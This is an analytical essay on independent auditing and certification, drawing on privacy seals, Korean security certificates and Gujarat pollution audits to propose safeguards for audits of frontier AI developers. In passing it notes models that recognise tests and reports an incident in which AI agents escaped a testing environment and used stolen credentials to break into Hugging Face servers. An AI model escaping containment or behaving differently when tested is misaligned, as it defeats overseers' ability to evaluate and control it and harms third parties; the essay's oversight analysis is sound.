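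The most damaging omission was a map of where personal data went. Gray argues that an auditor can hardly evaluate a privacy program without one, because the auditor cannot tell whether data has gone astray without knowing where it was supposed to go. A data map would have been relevant to Cambridge Analytica, where the problem was that an app developer had passed data to someone else. Gray also observes that most of the FTC's privacy cases come from problems that a company overlooked or failed to explain to users. Management's assertions are not useful evidence about problems that management has overlooked.

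Gray worked from redacted reports, so the full versions may have contained some of what she found missing. By late 2018 she was working for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google and advertises its privacy. However, her main point, about who set the criteria, does not depend on the redacted passages. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to the New York Times that an assessment, unlike an audit, measures a company against the company's own standard.

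The FTC's order was also open to interpretation. In June 2018, the New York Times reported that Facebook had given device makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to profile information, including data about users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes Facebook's defence that the device makers were "service providers", for which the order made an exception. An auditor who accepted that reading could have examined the data sharing thoroughly and still reported no violation.

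### What the FTC changed in 2019

In July 2019 the FTC announced a new order against Facebook and a $5 billion penalty. The assessor must now rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not base any finding primarily on statements by Facebook's management. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. It must also tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users, so the FTC no longer has to wait for the next assessment to learn of a case like Cambridge Analytica.

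The standard became more specific too. Facebook must review the privacy risks of new products before launch and remove app developers that fail to certify that they follow its rules. The rule on app developers still depends on their word, which had already proved unreliable in the Cambridge Analytica case, when Facebook accepted assurances that the data had been deleted. The FTC was also tightening its data security orders. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders* attributes that change to a federal appeals court ruling that struck down one of the agency's orders as "unenforceably vague".

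Some evidence suggests that the new kind of assessment finds more problems. In May 2023 the FTC said that Facebook's independent assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. PwC's earlier public reports contained nothing comparable. But the requirements and the assessor had both changed by then, so stricter rules on evidence may not fully explain the difference.

### Certified companies in South Korea

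The FTC's assessments covered individual companies that were already in trouble, whereas South Korea's ISMS-P is a national certificate for companies that manage information security and personal data properly. The government created it in 2018 by merging two older certificates, and Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says it is modelled on international security standards. Unlike TRUSTe's early seal, it had official backing and a respectable standard.

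Even so, 27 of the 263 certified companies had leaked data and none had lost its certificate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* (December 2025). The article gives no breach rate for similar companies without a certificate, so we cannot conclude that certification was useless. Large companies with a lot of personal data attract hackers and also have more reason to get certified. Four breaches from 2025 are more informative because they show what the certificate did not cover and what certifiers may have missed.

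In April 2025 hackers took data on 23,244,649 users of SK Telecom, a mobile operator. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) dates their first break-in to August 2021. The company stored more than 26 million SIM authentication keys without encryption and had never installed a security update released in 2016. Its ISMS-P certificate covered customer services such as its membership scheme, but not the mobile network, from which the hackers took the data. Even if the standard was good, SK Telecom did not have to apply it to its most important system.

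KT, another mobile operator, had the same gap. Hackers copied login credentials from the small base stations that KT installs in homes and used fake stations to enter its network for nearly a year, until September 2025. They obtained data on 16,647 subscribers and charged fraudulent payments to 368 of them. Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, fined KT, noted that its certificate covered only some of its IT services, and recommended extending the certificate to the telecommunications network (PIPC, 2026).

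Lotte Card, a credit card company, received its certificate on 12 August 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card Obtains Korea's Top Security Management Certification, ISMS-P*. Hackers began stealing its data two days later. By 27 August they had taken 200 gigabytes of data on 2.97 million customers, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. The Financial News' *Resident Registration Numbers Stored in Plain Text Logs* (2026) explains that Lotte Card had stored national identity numbers unencrypted in its payment logs. A certifier could have found these numbers by sampling the logs, if the payment system was within the certificate's scope.

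The breach at Coupang, an online retailer, exposed the data of 37.55 million people. It is the clearest failure of evidence, because Coupang's certificate covered its whole service. In February 2026 government investigators found that Coupang fell short of the certificate's own criteria on separating employees' duties and managing encryption keys (박, 2026, *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문*). The standard thus contained relevant requirements, and Coupang kept its certificate without meeting them. Either the certifier overlooked the problems when it renewed the certificate in March 2024, or they arose later and the follow-up checks did not find them.

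In June 2026 the regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won, of which 423.6 billion was for the breach and the rest for collecting data on people's activity on other companies' sites. South China Morning Post's *South Korea hits Coupang with record US$409 million fine for data breach* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding of "inadequate basic safeguards". Coupang is contesting the fine. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, which issued Coupang's certificate, has scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026 on whether to revoke it. Revocation would be the first since the scheme began. In December 2025 the government said that a company should in principle lose its certificate if a violation affects at least 10 million people.

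Weaker checks are at best a partial explanation for the breaches. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* reports a lawmaker's claim that breaches rose because the previous government had introduced simplified certificates with fewer on-site inspections. But the lawmaker belonged to a rival party, and SK Telecom's intruders had entered its network before that government took office.

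In April 2026 the government announced reforms to the standard's scope and the evidence assessors collect. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* reports that certificates will gradually have to cover all equipment connected with a certified service, including systems that hackers could reach from outside. Assessors will ask for live demonstrations and carry out more penetration tests, in which they try to break in as a hacker would. Companies with the greatest effect on the public will face the strictest of three levels of examination. Regular checks between assessments will replace what the government called a "snapshot" method.

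Shin & Kim add that a preliminary review will screen out companies that lack basic safeguards. The review will check encryption, security updates, and whether the heads of security and privacy have real authority. SK Telecom would have struggled with all three, since its privacy chief did not know how the breached network handled personal data. It is too early to know whether the reforms work. The government planned to start the regular checks in the second half of 2026 and the three levels in 2027.

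### A developer's own framework as the standard

An audit of a frontier developer against its own safety framework has the same weakness as the high jump that Gray describes. It can show whether the developer kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold. Another promises to "consider" biological risks before release. An auditor could easily catch the first developer breaking its promise, while the second could pass by holding a single meeting about biological risks. If customers and regulators look only at whether a developer passed its audit, developers have a reason to make their commitments vaguer.

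There are still good reasons to start with the developer's framework. AI lacks a settled external standard, and CDEI's interviews suggest that certification usually arrives late in a field's development. A developer knows its own models well and can update its framework faster than a regulator can revise a rule. If the framework is public, outside experts can at least see how demanding it is. One expert in Gray wanted companies to publish their requirements and risk assessments for the same reason.

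Checking whether a developer kept its promises is also valuable. An auditor with access to internal records can see whether the company ran the tests it described and whether it overrode the results to meet a launch date. A developer that expects this will find it harder to ignore its own rules.

The audit report should give separate conclusions on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practices with regulations and the industry's best practices as well as with its own policies. They also want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria. This would prevent the developer from designing the whole test, but auditors might reach different verdicts on the same company until they share a standard. The EU's approach suggests that a regulator could address this by approving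 a minimum list of risks and procedures that every framework must cover, while leaving developers free to promise more.

*AI Certification* recommends basing such requirements mainly on governance features that stay relevant as technology changes, and revising the technical criteria more often. A rule about who has authority to stop a release could last for years, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities to test for might need updating with every generation of models. Auditors should also state which version of the framework they used and report any changes made to it during the year. Otherwise a developer could weaken a promise shortly before breaking it and still receive a clean report.

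### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor can see and how much the auditor must trust the developer. With black-box access, the auditor can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system works inside, and white-box access gives a full view. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates below as very uncertain.

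| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, with some internal information | Glaring problems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access to key systems, internal records and staff in several departments | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
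| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model directly, for instance by checking whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. Some models can recognise tests, which makes the results harder to trust. The auditor learns about the company mostly from documents, interviews and management's written statements, and takes them largely at face value. An AAL-1 audit therefore provides much stronger evidence about the model than about the company. Its findings about a developer's internal procedures would deserve little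 more confidence than PwC's findings about Facebook.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether the developer ran them as described. The auditor also reads records of release decisions, asks employees how the company made those decisions in practice, and verifies that the model being examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it.

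Korea's experience suggests that AAL-2 would leave serious gaps. AAL-2 assumes that the areas the auditor samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The parts of SK Telecom that its certificate covered were not representative of the network that hackers attacked. An auditor of an AI developer might make a similar mistake by examining the public chatbot but overlooking a more capable model that only employees use, or by examining the chatbot's safeguards but overlooking weak protection for the files that contain the model. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors and recommend auditing the whole company to avoid them.

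KT had an unexamined network, and the privacy regulator found that it had also deleted records from ten infected servers and then misled investigators about what data it still had. The regulator discovered the deletion through digital forensics. An AAL-2 auditor relying on records KT supplied might well have missed it. AAL-3 comes closer to solving this problem because the auditor monitors systems over several years and tracks the developer's use of computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a visible gap. AAL-4 is for cases where even this is not enough, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Neither level was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, but they thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

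A higher assurance level means stronger evidence, but not necessarily a better standard. An AAL-3 audit that checked only whether a developer complied with a vague framework would establish with great confidence that the developer had met vague commitments. An audit report should therefore state the standard next to the assurance level.

### Cost and secrecy

Cost is a weak objection to AAL-2 for the largest developers. The estimated cost is $1 million or more, whereas Coupang was fined $409 million, mostly for a single breach. A smaller developer would feel the expense much more, which is a reason to demand less of companies whose models pose less risk, as Korea plans to do with its three levels. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, because the higher AALs need specialists in security, biology and the inner workings of models. They also take up the time of the developer's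 own staff.

A more serious objection is that an auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or reveal research to a competitor that uses the same auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Some of the necessary precautions are already used in company mergers, where a small team examines confidential material in an isolated environment and stays out of decisions in which it could use what it has learned. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on devices that the developer monitors.

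Newer methods would let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one of them, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such methods work on full-sized models, deep access will require developers to trust auditors with very valuable information. This is a reason for strict security rules for auditors and legal penalties for leaks, but not for letting developers alone decide what an auditor may see. Illinois has written access rights into its law.

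The public report needs less secrecy than the investigation. The redactions in the FTC's assessments made it hard for readers to judge either the standard or the tests. An AI auditor could publish the audit's scope, criteria and general methods, and disclose security weaknesses and trade secrets only to the board and, where appropriate, a regulator. The auditor should also say where the developer refused access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already allow. If auditors treated missing records the same way, a company in KT's position could not improve its result by deleting them.

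## Who pays and chooses the certifier

An auditor can have a demanding standard and full access to a company's records and still write the report the company wants. A certifier is captured when it serves the companies it certifies instead of the people who rely on its certificates. Edelman took the term from the researchers Rachel Greenstadt and Michael Smith and applied it to website certifiers because those certifiers were paid by the companies they certified.

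From outside, a captured certifier can look the same as an incompetent, underfunded or fraudulent one, since any of them can give a seal to a bad company. An incompetent certifier does not know how to find the problem, an underfunded one knows how but cannot afford the work, and a fraudulent one issues a report it knows to be false. A captured certifier may be skilled, well paid and careful to write nothing false, but it fails the people who rely on its seal by making choices that favour its client, such as defining the scope narrowly, accepting a manager's explanation or giving the company one more chance.

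Training can fix incompetence, higher fees can fix underfunding and prosecution can deter fraud, but none of these removes a certifier's incentive to please the client that hires it. If most of a certifier's errors favour its clients, that suggests this incentive is influencing its decisions, because an incompetent certifier should also fail some companies that deserve to pass. Changing who hires the certifier provides better evidence. If the same people then write more accurate reports, the old arrangement was distorting their work.

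### The argument from fees

The argument that fees lead to capture has four steps:

1. The company pays the certifier.
2. A dissatisfied company can take its business elsewhere.
3. Strict certifiers therefore lose customers to lenient ones.
4. Certifiers lower their standards to keep their customers.

Companies paid their certifiers in the early seal programs, and Edelman points out that a certifier earned a fee for certifying a site but not for rejecting one. But payment alone need not be a problem. Learner drivers in many countries pay for their tests but cannot buy a pass, because a public body sets the fee and chooses the examiner.

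A fee puts pressure on a certifier when the company paying it can leave. A website could switch to another seal or go without one. A legal duty to be audited means a company can't go without, but it can still look for a more agreeable auditor. For example, the FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an assessor, and Facebook hired PwC.

It is less certain that strict certifiers lose business. A company with good practices may prefer a strict certifier because its certificate is worth more. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence of this among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a reputation for accuracy let auditors charge more even though most of the market was corrupt. It also cites evidence of the opposite effect in credit ratings. The economists Strobl and Xia compared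 ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

The last step fits TRUSTe only partly. TRUSTe's written rules became more demanding in the late 1990s, when the FTC was threatening to ask for legislation, so political pressure can push a certifier to tighten its rules. Yet the share of untrustworthy sites among its members seems to have grown in the following years. Companies may put more pressure on how strictly a certifier applies its standard, which outsiders cannot see, than on the standard's public wording.

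### TRUSTe and BBBOnLine

TRUSTe was a non-profit until 2008. Fran Maier, who led it, worried that it would become "a boutique" unless it grew, and proposed turning it into a company funded by venture capital. The board was sceptical, and Maier told Xconomy (*The VeriSign of Privacy?*, 2011) that she had to threaten to resign before it agreed. She recalled that most clients did not care about TRUSTe's non-profit status and thought a bigger brand would be good for them. The investment firms Accel and Baseline put in $10 million in 2008.

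Chris Babel, TRUSTe's next chief executive, said in AdExchanger's *TRUSTe CEO Babel Discusses The Business Of The Trusted Intermediary* that the company could not have met the demands of a fast-growing privacy market without outside capital, which allowed it to invest in technology and staff. Better technology can make a certifier more competent. But investors also expect growth, and a certifier grows by signing up more of the companies it is supposed to judge. The FTC later charged TRUSTe with letting members continue to describe it as a non-profit.

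TRUSTe's problems began before it stopped being a non-profit in 2008. Edelman's membership data end in January 2006, and two of TRUSTe's founders had lost confidence in it well before then. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC in 1999 that it was "time to move away from a strict self-regulation approach". In 2002 Esther Dyson, a co-founder, called TRUSTe "a little too corporate" and said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. TRUSTe depended on its members' fees before and after 2008, so being a non-profit did little to make it independent.

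BBBOnLine shows that member fees do not always produce a lax certifier. When Edelman compared it with TRUSTe, BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999. BBBOnLine imposed about three dozen rules on members' privacy policies and practices, and its members were probably safer than TRUSTe's. Edelman credits the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation, which he thinks protected it against lax reviews, and its local offices, which were close enough to applicants to assess them. Certifying bad websites could also have damaged the reputation the Bureau had from its other work.

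But the stricter program did not last. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman checked its website, and it later closed the program to new applicants. In September 2007, TRUSTe offered an alternative to companies displaced by the closure (*Press Releases*, 2007). This is what we would expect from the argument about fees, but strictness may not have been the cause. The backlog of applicants may have driven companies away, although stricter certification often takes longer too.

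### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

A certifier can have a commercial reason to set a low standard even if it tests accurately and never lies. Edelman explained TRUSTe's low standard using a theoretical result from the economist Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999). In Lizzeri's model, companies know their own quality and customers do not. A certifier can discover each company's quality, and it decides in advance how much to charge and how much to reveal. Lizzeri showed that, under a range of conditions, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether a company meets some minimum standard.

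A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each company makes one sale and that the value of its service to the customer is between −$50 and $100, with every value equally common. A negative value means that the service does more harm than good. Customers assume that companies without a certificate are bad and refuse to buy from them.

If the certifier approves every company worth more than zero and reveals nothing else, customers will pay $50 to any certified company, the average value of the group. A company without a certificate sells nothing, so every company worth more than zero will pay a fee of almost $50. If the certifier instead publishes each company's exact value, a company worth $20 can charge only $20, so it will not pay $50 for a certificate. The certifier's best option is then to charge $50 and certify only companies worth more than that. These are half of the companies worth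 more than zero, so publishing exact values halves the certifier's earnings.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, the reverse of the race to the bottom that the argument from fees predicts. His result also assumes that a company cannot improve its quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal more when quality depends on how much companies invest in it, because companies otherwise have no reason to invest. Frontier developers can choose how much to invest in safety, so an audit that reported only a pass would miss a chance to reward the better developers.

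The effect of competition also depends on who chooses the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a market in which sellers choose what information to provide about themselves. In this model, simple pass/fail certificates tend to dominate, and a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests fewer sellers. The model also implies that a public authority could improve the market by raising the standard. Competition between auditors is therefore less risky if someone other than the developer sets the test and auditors must publish detailed results.

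### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence of what happens when companies stop hiring their own auditors comes from pollution control. In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for allowing industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution board.

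The system had strong safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

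The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board, starting in 2009. It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They kept 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
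- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

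The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so incompetence cannot explain the difference. The finding also qualifies an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Much of the bias disappeared when the auditors' pay no longer depended on the client. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

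Plants responded to honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

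The pollution board's use of penalties probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where companies expected a regulator to act on them.

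Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the staff doing the repeat checks might start colluding with auditors.

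In 2015 the pollution board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software that assigns auditors without input from officials. But 3ie reports that the board had still not introduced repeat checks at the plants by 2019. A former official said the board had first taken up the suggestions that were "practicable". Gujarat's permanent system therefore lacked a part the researchers considered important and may not have worked as well as the experiment.

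### Remedies for AI audits

Far fewer people can audit a frontier AI developer than can sample waste water. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations dedicated to independently evaluating the safety of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had between 21 and 50. Any remedy for capture must therefore be judged partly by how many of these people it would exclude.

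| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves unsolved | Cost when auditors are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | The auditor cannot earn more from an audit by passing the developer | The auditor may still hope for repeat business | Very low |
| Ban on selling advice to the audited developer | The auditor does not judge its own advice or protect a consulting contract | The developer still chooses the auditor | Experts must choose between advising a developer and auditing it |
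| Pooled funding | The developer does not control the auditor's pay | The developer may still choose the auditor | Low, but somebody must collect the money and set the fees |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may be careless or underfunded | The body may assign an auditor with the wrong skills |
| Rotation | Auditor and developer have less time to grow close | The next auditor may also want to please the developer | Each change wastes knowledge of the developer's systems |

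An obvious first step is to ban fees that depend on the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment up front. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a similar rule in its first standard. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

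Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A specialist firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each, exceeding either limit. It could comply by also auditing ordinary software companies, but its scarce experts might then spend less time on the models that matter most. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

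Personal ties raise the same difficulty, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task under an independent lead auditor. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the audit report discloses the arrangement and the lead auditor is able to judge the work.

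Pooled funding removes the developer's control over payment. The money could come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers or insurers. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer only has to pay for the losses its policy covers, so it may care much less about a catastrophe whose costs exceed the policy limit than about a data leak. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, and say there is little evidence on which would work best for AI.

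Assignment by a public body goes further than pooled funding because it stops the developer from choosing its auditor. The Gujarat experiment chose auditors at random from certified firms that had volunteered. That suited a standardised job, but an AI audit may need several kinds of specialist. A public body could list the teams that have the necessary skills and no serious conflicts of interest, and choose one at random. A developer could object to a team because of a specific conflict, such as work for a competitor, but not because it disliked the team's last report. If only one team qualifies for a task, assignment adds little, and the developer's competitors will probably have to use the same team.

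Rotation is the weakest of these remedies for frontier AI. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but false reporting was still common because each new auditor also wanted the next contract. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems and decisions work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A term of about three years that the developer could not end early or renew would keep more of that knowledge than yearly rotation and give the auditor less reason to please the developer.

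Repeat checks may be the easiest of the Gujarat measures to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests and reread some of the records the auditor used. This would take less work than a second full audit. If auditors did not know which parts would be checked, they would have to do every part properly. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could do some of these checks without competing for the auditor's clients.

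Training more auditors would make every remedy cheaper, but it could also lower quality. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) described a shortage of qualified AI auditors and warned that organisations selling auditor credentials might compete by offering quicker and cheaper courses. They want policymakers to set minimum requirements for training. Otherwise, the pressure to be lenient could move from audits to auditors' qualifications.

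### Dependence on access and staff

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have usually taken part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have had considerable power over the terms. An auditor that wants to test a developer's next model needs to keep the developer's goodwill, so it may soften a conclusion or leave out a damaging detail, even if nobody asks it to. Pooled funding does not solve this problem. A legal right to access would help, because the developer could no longer withhold its next model from an auditor that had criticised the last one.

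Auditors also depend on what employees tell them. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely a developer's staff can talk to an outside evaluator. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

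OpenAI said the reason was a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

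The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee with good intentions can mishandle them while talking to an evaluator. A company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone who told an evaluator too much. Chan reports no evidence that METR changed its findings under pressure. But the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, future auditors may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

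The terms of an audit could reduce this risk by stating in advance what employees may share. They could give the auditor the right to interview staff without managers present, specify a secure channel for confidential material, and bar the developer from punishing anyone for answering the auditor's questions through that channel. They could also require the developer to notify whoever assigned the auditor before dismissing an employee it believed had broken the rules. Clear rules would also protect the developer, since employees would know which secrets to keep out of ordinary emails and calls with the auditor.

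## What certifiers do when a member breaks the rules

An independent, well-informed auditor still has to decide what to do when it finds that a company has broken the rules. Privacy certifiers had about seven options, which differed in how much people outside the company would learn.

| Response | What it means for the company | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | It fixes the problem at the certifier's request | Nothing |
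| Required changes | It must fix the problem to keep its certificate | Usually nothing |
| On-site audit | It must open its records and systems to an examiner | Nothing, unless the certifier publishes the result |
| Public notice | It has to explain itself to customers | What went wrong |
| Suspension | It cannot use the seal until it fixes the problem | That the seal has gone, but not always why |
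| Revocation | It loses the seal | That the seal has gone, but not always why |
| Referral to a regulator | It faces an agency with legal powers | Often nothing until the agency acts |

A certifier that revokes a company's certification loses a fee and any further influence over the company. TRUSTe (2007) said it could suspend or terminate members and described referral to regulators as a last resort.

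### Complaints to TRUSTe

TRUSTe relied mostly on complaints to find out when a website had broken its rules. According to TRUSTe's *Speak Up!*, a page for consumers, anyone with an unresolved privacy problem could fill in a "Watchdog" form, and TRUSTe would investigate and "mediate a solution". Mediation can help someone who is stuck on a mailing list, but it is less suitable for a practice that affects a million people, because the company can satisfy the one person who complained and continue the practice.

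Edelman went through the monthly reports TRUSTe published on these complaints. TRUSTe had received 3,416 since January 2003. It did not conclude from any of them that a member had to change its operations, privacy statement or privacy practices, and none led to an on-site audit or a revocation. Edelman also cites a TRUSTe fact sheet, according to which TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years.

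Zero is surprisingly low, even though some complaints were probably misunderstandings or were about things the rules did not cover, and members may have fixed some problems before TRUSTe had to order anything. If one complaint in 500 had exposed a breach that TRUSTe needed to correct, we would expect about seven such cases among 3,416 complaints. The chance of seeing none would be about one in a thousand, assuming the complaints were independent.

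The period covered by the 3,416 complaints is unclear. TRUSTe stopped updating its complaint reports in June 2004 and resumed in spring 2006, after Edelman circulated a draft of his paper. He writes that hundreds of complaints arrived each month, so the total may cover only the year and a half before the reports stopped. He suggests that regulators could require certifiers to publish complaints or tabulate complaints on their own, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Either step would have exposed the gap in TRUSTe's reports much sooner, but neither would reveal harms that nobody complains about.

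### Gratis Internet and harms that users cannot see

People may never find out that a website has sold their data, and so never complain. Even when users do complain, a certifier may learn little, as in the case of Gratis Internet, a company that offered free iPods.

TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 after user complaints and cleared it. New York's attorney general sued Gratis in March 2006. According to MediaPost's *Spitzer Sues Web Company For Selling E-Mail Lists*, he alleged that in June 2004 Gratis had sold data on about 7.2 million people to Datran Media, an email marketing company. In return, Datran was to give Gratis half of what advertisers paid it to email those people. Datran agreed to pay $1.1 million to close the investigation into its part. Gratis maintained its innocence and had not settled when Datamation reported on the case later that year.

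The attorney general had much better evidence than any user could have supplied. Pinsent Masons' *website operator charged with privacy breach* describes a suit based on data-sharing contracts and on testimony from marketers who had dealt with Gratis. The suit also alleged that Gratis had repeatedly and falsely denied sharing data during the attorney general's investigation. A certifier that depends on the accused company's answers will clear any company that is willing to lie. TRUSTe could question Gratis, but it had no power to make Datran, which was not a member, hand over a contract.

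TRUSTe said in its *Statement Related to Datran Settlement and Gratis Internet* that it had revoked Gratis's certificate on 9 February 2005. This was more than a year before the lawsuit but, if the attorney general's account is correct, about eight months after the sale to Datran. The statement gives no reason for the revocation and mentions no referral to the authorities. TRUSTe also said that public enforcement "complemented" its own role, which is a sensible division of labour if the certifier tells the enforcers what it knows.

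TRUSTe could have looked for evidence without any legal powers. It could have signed up to Gratis with an email address it used nowhere else, as SiteAdvisor did with the sites it rated. Messages to that address from unknown marketers would have been strong evidence that Gratis had passed it on.

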